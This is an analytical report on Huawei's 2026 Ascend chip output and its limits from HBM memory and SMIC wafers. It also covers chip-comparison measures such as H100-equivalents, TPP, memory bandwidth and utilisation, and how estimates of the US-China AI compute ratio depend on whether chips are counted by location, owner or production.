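Patel and colleagues thought that supply through these two distributors had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it. A year later, Chinese chipmakers were relying more and more on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The Information could not establish the full extent of the smuggling. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

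Excluding all the chips that depend on smuggling reduces the total from 1.5 million to 1.27 million. If Chinese factories also fail to deliver HBM in volume in 2026, the total falls to 1.03 million, of which nearly three-quarters are 950PRs.

### A chip built around slower memory

Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, and fewer than in 2025. They had dismissed slower memory, but Huawei built the 950PR around it. For chips with HBM, the predicted decline still agrees with Epoch AI's figures of 750,000 in 2026 against a total of 800,000 Ascends in 2025. The 950PR therefore accounts for all of the growth in output.

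Sources disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, a proprietary form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware also describes it as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it isn't HBM, citing the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory seems too far from the logic dies. It thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, though CXMT might have designed something special for Huawei.

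The published speed fits Epoch AI's explanation. The 950PR reads 1,600 GB a second from memory, which would take about 1,200 connections at the top speed of CXMT's LPDDR5X, only slightly more than a single HBM stack has. If the memory is HBM after all, the 750,000 950PRs draw on the same scarce supply as the 950DT, and Epoch AI's total is probably too high.

The 950PR is meant for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before it starts to answer. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads the parameters only once. With the 70-billion-parameter model and a 2,000-token prompt, the 950PR would spend 44 milliseconds reading the parameters and 280 milliseconds on arithmetic, so faster memory would hardly help.

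During decode, the stage when the model writes its answer, the 950PR could produce at most 23 tokens a second for one user, compared with 57 on the 950DT. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the 950PR would need more than 300 simultaneous users and enough memory to hold all their conversations, while the 950DT would need 125 users.

An operator can use 950PRs to process prompts and 950DTs to write the answers. This works well for jobs such as summarising long documents, where the prompt is long and the answer short. It helps less with models that write out long chains of reasoning, or with reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model generates large amounts of text. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory because of reinforcement learning and large-scale deployment. They underestimated how many chips Huawei would make with it, but their objection still applies to the chips'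 performance. Without enough 950DTs, 750,000 950PRs would contribute much less to generating text than their peak speed suggests.

### Does memory or SMIC set the limit?

Epoch AI's production estimates assume that HBM limits the output of chips that use it, so they are not evidence that it does. The behaviour of buyers and sellers is better evidence. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. According to Stan's account of The Information's report, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, which would be of little help if it had too few logic dies. CXMT's decision to start production with such poor yields also suggests that customers are desperate for HBM.

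The price of a 950PR card rose from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September, according to The Standard. That is a larger percentage increase than the 910C's, from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. If only HBM were scarce, the 950PR should have stayed cheap. A shortage of SMIC wafers could explain the increase, and The Straits Times reports a constraint on Huawei's production capacity. But the increase could also have come from ordinary memory, which became much more expensive, or from customers who bought a 950PR because they could not get a 950DT.

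Counting dies gives a more direct test. Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 910Cs would require about 1.08 million logic dies, allowing for packaging losses. By SemiAnalysis's shipment figures, Huawei had used about 2.77 million dies by the end of 2025. If SMIC made 1.5 million dies that year, as McGuire reads SemiAnalysis's claim, Huawei had about 1.6 million left over from SMIC and TSMC together, enough to make all the 910Cs without new wafers.

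If SMIC made 0.5 million dies in 2025, the most that the US Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 chips would allow, about 0.6 million dies were left for 2026, and SMIC would have to make the other 0.45 million that year. At 14 working dies per wafer, that takes about 2,700 wafers a month. The 950PR and 950DT need another 4,400 a month at the same defect density, which brings the total to about 7,100. The total would be higher if SMIC had made fewer dies in 2025.

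SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month would be more than enough for this, but Nikkei's estimate leaves fewer than 7,000 after phone processors, which is too few. Memory is therefore the tighter limit on Ascends with HBM unless SMIC's capacity is near Nikkei's figure. If the 950PR's memory is plentiful, the supply of wafers would limit its output first.

### What more memory would change

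A modest amount of extra HBM would lead almost directly to more chips. One million additional stacks suitable for the 950DT would be enough for 200,000 of those chips, and SMIC would need only about 830 more wafers a month to supply the dies.

A large increase in HBM supply would use up the spare wafers. Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At an 80% packaging yield, that would take 12.5 million logic dies. SMIC would need a die yield of about 65% to make them from the 20,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis considers sufficient for Ascend. At the 18% yield estimated earlier, even all 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026 would produce only about 10 million dies, so SMIC's output would become the limit well before Huawei reached 5 million chips.

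The speed of each chip would also matter more. A company's output of computing power equals the memory it can obtain multiplied by the computing power it installs per GB. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and installs 2.7 times as much computing power with each GB. Even if Huawei's HBM supply matched Nvidia's, Huawei would produce only a little over a third as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB to grow to ninefold by 2028, even as Chinese HBM production grows.

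Huawei could narrow that difference by putting more logic dies in each chip, but this would use more of SMIC's wafers for the same amount of memory. Two extra dies in every 950DT would double both its peak speed and its demand for wafers. The alternative is to fit more transistors on each die, but SMIC's lack of EUV machines limits its ability to do this.

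## Converting chips into floating-point output

The 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit before adding them up. The choice of unit matters a lot. One Nvidia B300, the strongest chip of the Blackwell generation, equals two Ascend 950DTs by memory bandwidth but nearly seven by peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic. These are peak figures, and speed on real work also depends on software, networks and failures.

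### H100-equivalents

The most common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100e by dividing the chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second). FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, and "dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication instead of skipping some that involve zeros.

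The Ascend 910C has no FP8 circuits. Epoch AI therefore takes its speed in the 16-bit format, FP16, and divides it by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the 910C at 752 TFLOPS. The two main Ascend chips then convert as follows:

950DT: 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 H100e

910C: 752 ÷ 989 = 0.76 H100e

By this measure, the older 910C counts as one and a half 950DTs. But the 950DT is faster for models that run in FP8, at 1,000 TFLOPS, because the 910C doesn't support FP8 and has to use 16-bit arithmetic at 752 TFLOPS. Operators can partly avoid this slowdown on the 910C by converting the model to 8-bit integers, which it supports.

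At these rates, Huawei's 2026 output is about 868,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. The 910C makes up 29% of the chips but 38% of the computing power, so using the 950's speed for every Ascend chip would underestimate the total.

### Total processing performance

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

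TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second. Chipmakers count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is therefore the advertised speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The 2023 rule controlled any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

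If a chip's score varies by format, the highest score counts. This rule doesn't change the scores of the H100 or the Ascend chips, but it raises the B300's by a third or more.

| Chip | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 1.00 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| B300 | 2,250–2,500 | About 4,500–5,000 | 13,500 | 2.3–2.5 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
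| Ascend 910C | 752 | None | None | 0.76 | 12,032 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | About 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 8,000 | 4.0 |

The entries marked "about" are estimates based on the assumption that halving the number of bits doubles the speed, as it does on the H100. The B300 has a range because sources disagree about its 16-bit speed. Blablová and Rahman list 2,500 TFLOPS, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a training run on B300s, uses 2,250.

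The B300 is equivalent to 3.4 H100s by total processing power (TPP) but only 2.3 to 2.5 by FP8 speed. Epoch AI's main text describes converting chips by TPP, while a note gives a rule based on FP8 speed. Anyone who reuses its totals needs to know which rule applies, because the choice changes the American figures in a comparison but not the Chinese ones.

The same export rule also uses TPP divided by the area of a chip's logic dies, to cover small chips that customers could combine. This figure is about 9 per square millimetre for the 910C and about 10 for the 950DT. Since the 950DT performs slightly better per square millimetre, it is slower overall only because it has 40% less logic silicon.

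### How number formats change the gap

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits because the same circuits and wires can handle more of them at once. The lower precision does more harm during training than when a model is answering questions. Developers train models mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, but many models can run in 4-bit formats once trained.

At FP4, the B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. At FP8 the B300 is 4.5 to 5 times as fast, and the ratio should be about the same at FP16. Its lead is larger at FP4 because Nvidia designed it to run nearly three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, instead of the usual twice. A sevenfold lead per chip is therefore a fair estimate for serving a model in 4-bit numbers, but it overstates Nvidia's advantage in training at higher precision.

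A simpler error is to compare one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed. Some chips can skip part of the arithmetic when a model's parameters contain zeros in a suitable pattern, and manufacturers may advertise the resulting higher, "sparse" speed. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that this method tends to reduce a model's accuracy and takes extra effort during training. Nvidia's sparse figures are normally twice its dense ones, so dividing the 950DT's dense speed by the H100's sparse speed would rate the 950DT at 0.25 H100e instead of 0.51. TPP counts only dense speed.

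Sources can also disagree about a chip's dense speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 600,000 of the older Ascend 910Bs as about 202,000 H100e, or 0.34 each. Blablová and Rahman's figure of 376 TFLOPS for the same chip gives 0.38 each, or 228,000 in total.

### Memory bandwidth

How fast a chip generates text depends more on its memory bandwidth than on its peak arithmetic speed. The B300 has only twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, at 8 TB/s against 4 TB/s. The 950DT has more bandwidth than the H100, although it has half the arithmetic speed. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, and so the same H100e, but its bandwidth is only 1.6 TB/s.

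Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 export controls. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, so the about 1.5 million that China bought add only 224,000 H100e to a national total. But the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving models. A count in H100e therefore undervalues China's capacity to run models.

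Huawei's 2026 output can be converted into B300s in three ways:

| Measure | 2026 Ascend output in B300-equivalents |
|---|---|
| TPP | 254,000 |
| Dense FP8, with FP16 for the 910C | 340,000–380,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 482,000 |

The chips are the same in every row, so the nearly twofold spread comes entirely from the choice of measure.

Cost comparisons also depend on which measure is used. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips tie on bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT may now offer less bandwidth per dollar than the B300 because of the 60% rise in its price since then.

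US regulators now use both measures. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), American companies can apply for case-by-case review of sales to China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of such a chip. The B300 exceeds both limits, while the 950DT, which is not an American chip, is well below both.

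### Measuring utilisation

For training, engineers usually report utilisation as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, defines as:

MFU = FLOP/s that the model's own calculations require ÷ peak FLOP/s of all the chips

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. A model with 40 billion active parameters therefore needs 240 billion operations per token. If 1,000 H100s process a million tokens a second, they do 240 PFLOPS of useful work out of a 16-bit peak of 989, an MFU of 24%.

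The best-known Ascend result comes from Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which reports an MFU of 30.0% when training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This shows that Ascends can train a large model at a respectable speed. But the Pangu team used simulations to choose a model design that suited the chips, and it could get help from Huawei, which made them. An outside developer with its own design would probably get a lower MFU.

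Nvidia users have published lower figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300s. *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes Turkish legal models trained on H100s, reports medians of 20.3% to 20.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 18.7% for one with 4 billion. The models and the engineering effort differ, and a faster chip is harder to keep supplied with data, so these figures don't show that Ascends are more efficient. At 21% of 2,250 TFLOPS, a B300 delivers about 470 TFLOPS, compared with the roughly 225 that a 910C would deliver at 30%.

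Researchers also count attention operations differently. In attention, a model relates each token only to earlier ones, so it uses about half the possible pairs of tokens. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Ascend systems, counts only these pairs. Other researchers count all possible pairs, which makes utilisation look higher. Attention accounts for 26.5% of the operations in a small Ascend model in *ForgeTrain* (2026). Halving that part of the count would lower the reported MFU by about 13%, for example from 30% to 26%. In the Beam run, attention was only about 2% of the total, so the choice made little difference.

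The peak used to calculate MFU can vary too. *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses about 353 TFLOPS per chip, close to half the 910C's 752, so "chip" there probably means one of the 910C's two dies. Two such dies would total 706 TFLOPS, so the same run's MFU would be about 6% lower if calculated with a peak of 752.

A direct comparison between chips avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found in its tests that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, although its theoretical peak is 76% of the H100's. Blablová and Rahman convert this result into 593 TFLOPS, or about 80% of the 910C's peak. That seems too high, because they take 60% of the H100's theoretical peak, which the H100 does not reach in practice. SemiAnalysis measured 700 to 750 TFLOPS on the H100 in large matrix multiplications. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450 TFLOPS, or 56% to 60% of the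 910C's peak.

If the 60% figure holds more widely, H100e overstates the 910C's performance by about a quarter, which is modest compared with the uncertainty in the number of chips. But the figure comes from a single developer's tests, and large training clusters may do worse.

### CANN, CUDA and DeepSeek's R2

Much of the difference between peak and delivered speed comes from software. Developers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of programming tools and libraries. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, appeared in 2018 or 2019, more than a decade after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complain of crashes, bugs and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to customers including Baidu and Tencent to move their training code from CUDA to CANN.

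Software can affect a chip's performance more than a generation of hardware does. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests of two software packages for serving models on the same Nvidia system. At about 35 tokens a second for each user, one package produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and the other 9,228, nearly five times as many. Huawei could therefore gain a lot from better software without making more chips, but Nvidia's customers can improve their software too.

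The best-known failure, according to Epoch AI, came when DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascends. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's account is second-hand and doesn't identify the fault, which could have been in the chips, the network or CANN. The failure is compatible with the Pangu result, because Huawei could fit its own model to the hardware, while DeepSeek was using a design it had developed on Nvidia chips.

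The failure is also becoming less typical. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models and are starting to power training runs. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and is connecting it to PyTorch, a framework many AI developers use. The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for CUDA's programming style, which should make existing code easier to adapt. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could improve CANN by exposing its faults, as American ones did for CUDA, but still considers CANN years behind.

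As of July 2025, Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for the largest runs elsewhere. Communication between chips takes up more time as a cluster grows, so the 30% utilization that Huawei reached on 6,000 chips may not hold on 100,000.

### Failures and power

When a chip fails, a large training run usually has to stop and resume from a saved copy of the model. Restarts lowered the average MFU in the Beam run from 21% to 18%. Slower chips lead to more restarts because a developer needs more chips for the same run.

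If each chip fails once in five years on average and each failure sets a run back 15 minutes, a run on 5,000 B300s would stop about every 8.8 hours and lose roughly 3% of its time. Matching its FP8 speed would take up to 25,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. A run on that many chips would stop about every 1.75 hours and lose about 13% of its time. Real failure rates for Ascend chips are not public. Engineers can reduce these losses with spare chips and faster restarts.

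Power use also rises with the number of chips. Blablová and Rahman list a maximum of 700 watts for the 910C and 1,200 for the B300. At FP16, that is about 1.1 TFLOPS per watt for the 910C and 2.1 for the B300. A data centre with a fixed power supply could therefore get about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic from B300s, before counting cooling and networks. Where electricity is plentiful, the 910C's lower efficiency raises costs but doesn't limit total computing power.

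### Linking hundreds or thousands of chips

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. The table's figures for each system are the single-chip figures multiplied by the number of chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at FP16 | 289 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
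| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Maximum power of the chips alone | 269 kW | 86 kW |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 1.6 times the 16-bit arithmetic throughput and twice the memory bandwidth of an NVL72 rack. Its network is also better for jobs that need more than 72 chips, because each chip keeps 0.4 TB/s of bandwidth across all 384 chips, while data leaving an NVL72 rack slows to 0.1 TB/s per chip. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems.

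Mixture-of-experts models benefit most. An operator can spread a model's "experts", the parts that handle different tokens, across hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer parameters. The chips then exchange many very small messages. Speed depends more on how quickly a chip can send each message than on its link's bandwidth, so Huawei's lower bandwidth matters less.

But the comparison depends on the number format. At FP8, 72 B300s reach about 360 PFLOPS and overtake Huawei's CloudMatrix, unless the CloudMatrix's operator can use 8-bit integers instead. At FP4, the B300s reach 972 PFLOPS. The CloudMatrix also uses more than five times as many chips and three times as much power.

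Huawei scheduled its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, for the last quarter of 2026. At 1 PFLOPS per chip, it would have a peak of about 8,200 PFLOPS at FP8, equal to about 4,100 H100s.

In CloudMatrix and the NVL72, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups through another layer of switches. Data for a distant chip passes through links that other traffic may already be using. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, probably counting both directions, but this is only the speed of the chip's own connection to the network. Data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

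Software can keep most communication between neighbouring chips, which suits some workloads well. To judge how the system performs on other workloads, outsiders would need its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the chips can send data to the other half. Huawei has not published this figure, and Epoch AI finds too little evidence from production use to conclude that the system makes up for weaker chips.

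Linking chips does not increase the number that Huawei can make. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs, but their combined peak output would be the same in ordinary eight-chip servers. A good network raises the share of that peak that a large job can use, so it belongs in the utilisation term.

### Choosing a measure

The best starting point for comparing chips for large-model training is dense speed in the format the developer uses, multiplied by utilisation at the planned cluster size. At FP8, a B300's rated speed is 4.5 to 5 times that of a 950DT. If the B300s ran at 35% utilisation and the 950DTs at 20%, the gap would grow to 8 to 9 times. If the B300s ran at 20% and the 950DTs at 30%, it would shrink to 3 to 3.3 times. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's users to get higher utilisation, which is likely given the state of CANN, but the published runs are too different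 from one another to show how much higher.

Estimating how well a chip can serve users takes two measures, arithmetic speed for processing prompts and memory bandwidth for writing answers. A better test than either would compare chips' total tokens per second on the same model, at the same speed for each user. ChinaTalk considers the real performance of Huawei's chips and software an open question until independent testers can run such comparisons.

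H100e is a reasonable unit for national totals as long as every chip is rated by its dense throughput and the format rule stays the same. It is less suitable for a country with many chips like the H20, so total memory bandwidth should be reported alongside it.

Utilisation affects national totals differently when analysts start from demand. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100e to train and serve its models. It then assumes the whole fleet runs at 20% utilisation, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

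That estimate also assumes 80% utilisation for training. This is plausible as the share of hours the chips are busy, but not as a share of peak speed, since the training runs described above reached 18% to 30% of peak speed. If the 80% refers to peak speed, the estimate's training cluster of 128,000 H100e is too small by a factor of roughly three to four.

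## What the tenfold figure counts

Commentators often say that the United States has ten times as much AI computing power as China. The number means little without a definition, because people use "the gap" for at least four quantities:

- the stock of chips inside each country, whoever owns them
- the stock that each country's companies own, wherever the chips are
- the chips that each country acquires in a year from every source, including imports and smuggling
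- the chips that each country's companies produce in a year

If an American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance, the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. Neither count includes them in China's total, although a Chinese company uses them.

### The published ratios

The lowest ratio comes from a list of known clusters, or groups of AI chips that work together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of their performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5. Customs records give a higher ratio. An October 2026 update in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of 7.

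The gap is larger when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The American companies' share was 12 to 14 times as large, depending on how far the Chinese share exceeded 5%.

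Production ratios are larger still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e, chips rated by peak speed against Nvidia's H100) in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million, 26 times as many. McGuire estimates Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, compares Huawei's production with all American production. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites its 2026 figures of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States. The institute separately estimates that the United States would acquire 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise.

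Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It forecasts that the ratio will peak at 7 in 2027 if Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies, and at 12 if Washington strictly enforces controls on renting, smuggling and sales.

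| Source | Date | Scope | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 2025 | Known clusters, by location | 5 |
| Epoch AI | 2022 to mid-2026 | All chips supplied, by location | 7 |
| Rhodium Group | 2027 forecast | Stock in the US against all computing power available to Chinese firms | 7, or 12 with strict enforcement |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Stock of five US companies against that of all Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 12–14 |
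| McGuire | 2025, 2026, 2027 | Yearly production, Nvidia against Huawei | 20, 25, 50 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Yearly production, Nvidia against Huawei | 26 |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | Yearly additions, with no US chips reaching China | 31 |
| Feith | 2026 | Yearly production, all US designers against Huawei | 43–111 |

### Where a ratio of ten could come from

None of these sources states a tenfold gap. The closest match is Epoch AI's finding that about 10% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to China. This share of the world's total is easy to misread as a tenth of the American total. The United States received 72%, so China received about a seventh as much.

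If China has a tenth of the world's computing power, the United States can have at most nine times as much, and only if it has all the rest. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, avoids the mistake of treating that share as a tenfold gap and reports Epoch AI's estimate as more than 7 to 1.

Readers could make the same error with ChinaTalk's April 2026 count. ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100e, more than an eighth of the roughly 20 million that leading chip designers had sold. If Americans could use all the rest, they would have about six times as much computing power as China.

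Another tenfold figure compares revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Someone who remembers the percentage but not what it measures could easily apply it to chips.

Two sources give a sixteenfold figure instead, but they differ on what it counts. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays a press account of an Institute for Progress study that found the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China for training AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same multiple for AI computing power in general, without the restriction to training. Both put Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, so they probably rely on the same research.

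The ratio of 16 cannot describe all the computing power in the two countries. The study credits China with 4.6 million H100e of all kinds in 2026, and sixteen times that is 74 million. But the whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If Nvidia adds 23 million in 2026 and the other American designers together add another 23 million, the world total would be only 66 million.

### Clusters and customs records

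Researchers who count clusters collect reports of individual AI supercomputers, estimate each one's performance and add up the results by country. They can include smuggled chips if they know about the data centre that holds them, but they miss unreported data centres. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that uses Epoch AI's cluster data, puts the coverage at 10% to 20% of global performance. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

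Gaps in the list do not distort the ratio if it covers the same share of each country's capacity. Otherwise:

true ratio = listed ratio × (share of Chinese capacity listed ÷ share of American capacity listed)

If the list covered 10% of China's capacity and 20% of America's, a listed ratio of 5 would mean a true ratio of 2.5. With the percentages reversed, the true ratio would be 10. The lower ratio seems more likely because of Chinese secrecy. But the customs and ownership estimates are both above 5, which suggests that the list also missed many American chips or that the gap has grown since.

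Customs records let analysts estimate a country's computing power without finding each data centre. In principle, they add the country's imports of AI chips and servers to its domestic production, subtract its exports, and convert the result into computing power. The conversion is difficult because customs forms record the type of product and its value but not the speed of the chips, which can vary widely. According to Banyan Hill, Epoch AI estimates that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China was therefore at most a little over half as fast as the world average.

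Smuggled chips sometimes show up in these records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Whether an analyst counts those servers in China or Malaysia depends on which country's records the analyst uses.

Both methods count chips by location, so they are a poor measure of who uses the chips. A cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia adds nothing to China's share, and an American company can rent out chips in the United States to anyone.

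### Counting by owner

To measure ownership, Epoch AI estimates how many chips the main designers have sold and who bought them, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. It estimates that the five American companies' share was 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the world total is 20 million H100e, their share is 14.2 million. Google alone owns about 5 million, more than four times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

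ChinaTalk's April count, which uses much of the same data, breaks down the Chinese share. Chinese customers had legally bought foreign chips equal to about 460,000 H100e, and Huawei had supplied about 700,000 H100e more. The total, 1.16 million H100e, is 5.8% of the world total, which gives a ratio of 12. If the Chinese share is closer to 5%, the ratio is 14.

Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so they leave out Cambricon and other smaller Chinese chip designers. They also leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The table adds these sources one at a time, using ChinaTalk's April estimates for the smaller designers and rented computing power, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. The American figure stays at 14.2 million.

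| What the Chinese total includes | Million H100e | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 | 12 |
| The above and other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 | 10 |
| The above and smuggled chips | 2.03 | 7 |
| The above and computing power rented abroad | 3.05 | 5 |

The table shows a tenfold gap only when the total for China excludes more than half of the computing power Chinese companies could use.

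Adding smuggled chips lowers the ratio to 7, the same as in the customs-based estimate. At 2.03 million H100e, China also has about 10% of the world total. The two methods may agree more closely than their published ratios do, and most of the difference may come from smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese designers. Some of the agreement could be coincidence, because the customs estimate runs six months longer and its American share counts every chip in the United States, not just those of five companies.

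The American figure of 14.2 million is also incomplete because it leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, which owns large data centres, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Including them would raise every ratio in the table.

### Legal purchases and the H200

Nvidia designed a series of chips for China that complied with American export rules. The first were the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 rules restricted both. The H20 followed and stayed on sale until April 2025. China bought nearly 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s added only twice as many H100 equivalents (H100e).

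ChinaTalk is more confident in its estimate of legal purchases, 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, than in its estimate for any other category. The sellers are listed companies, and their accounts give a good idea of how much they sold to China.

The H200 could change these numbers quickly because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory bandwidth. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China, and the rule on case-by-case licences followed in January 2026. According to ServerNews, exporters must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, and the chips must be tested independently in the United States. The Institute for Progress points out that the rule does not explain how officials should judge whether an export would divert chips from American customers.

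Evidence of actual deliveries is weak. In April ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were unconfirmed and appeared to be in regulatory limbo. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market. It also cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington rolls back its H200 licences, which suggests that Washington had granted some by December. But a licence does not prove a delivery, so estimates for 2026 should not assume that large numbers of H200s arrived.

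In McGuire's scenario, 3 million H200s exported to China would add 3 million H100e to Huawei's 880,000, giving China 3.88 million in a single year. Nvidia would have 20 million left for everyone else, and the ratio would fall from 26 to about 5.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the low end, the ratio of 7 in the table rises to nearly 9, and at the high end it falls to just under 5. Uncertainty about smuggling alone therefore spans most of the gap between the cluster estimate and the tenfold figure.

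The range is wide because the evidence comes mostly from criminal indictments and journalism, as Epoch AI explains. These reveal only the smuggling that someone discovered. A single case can also change an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

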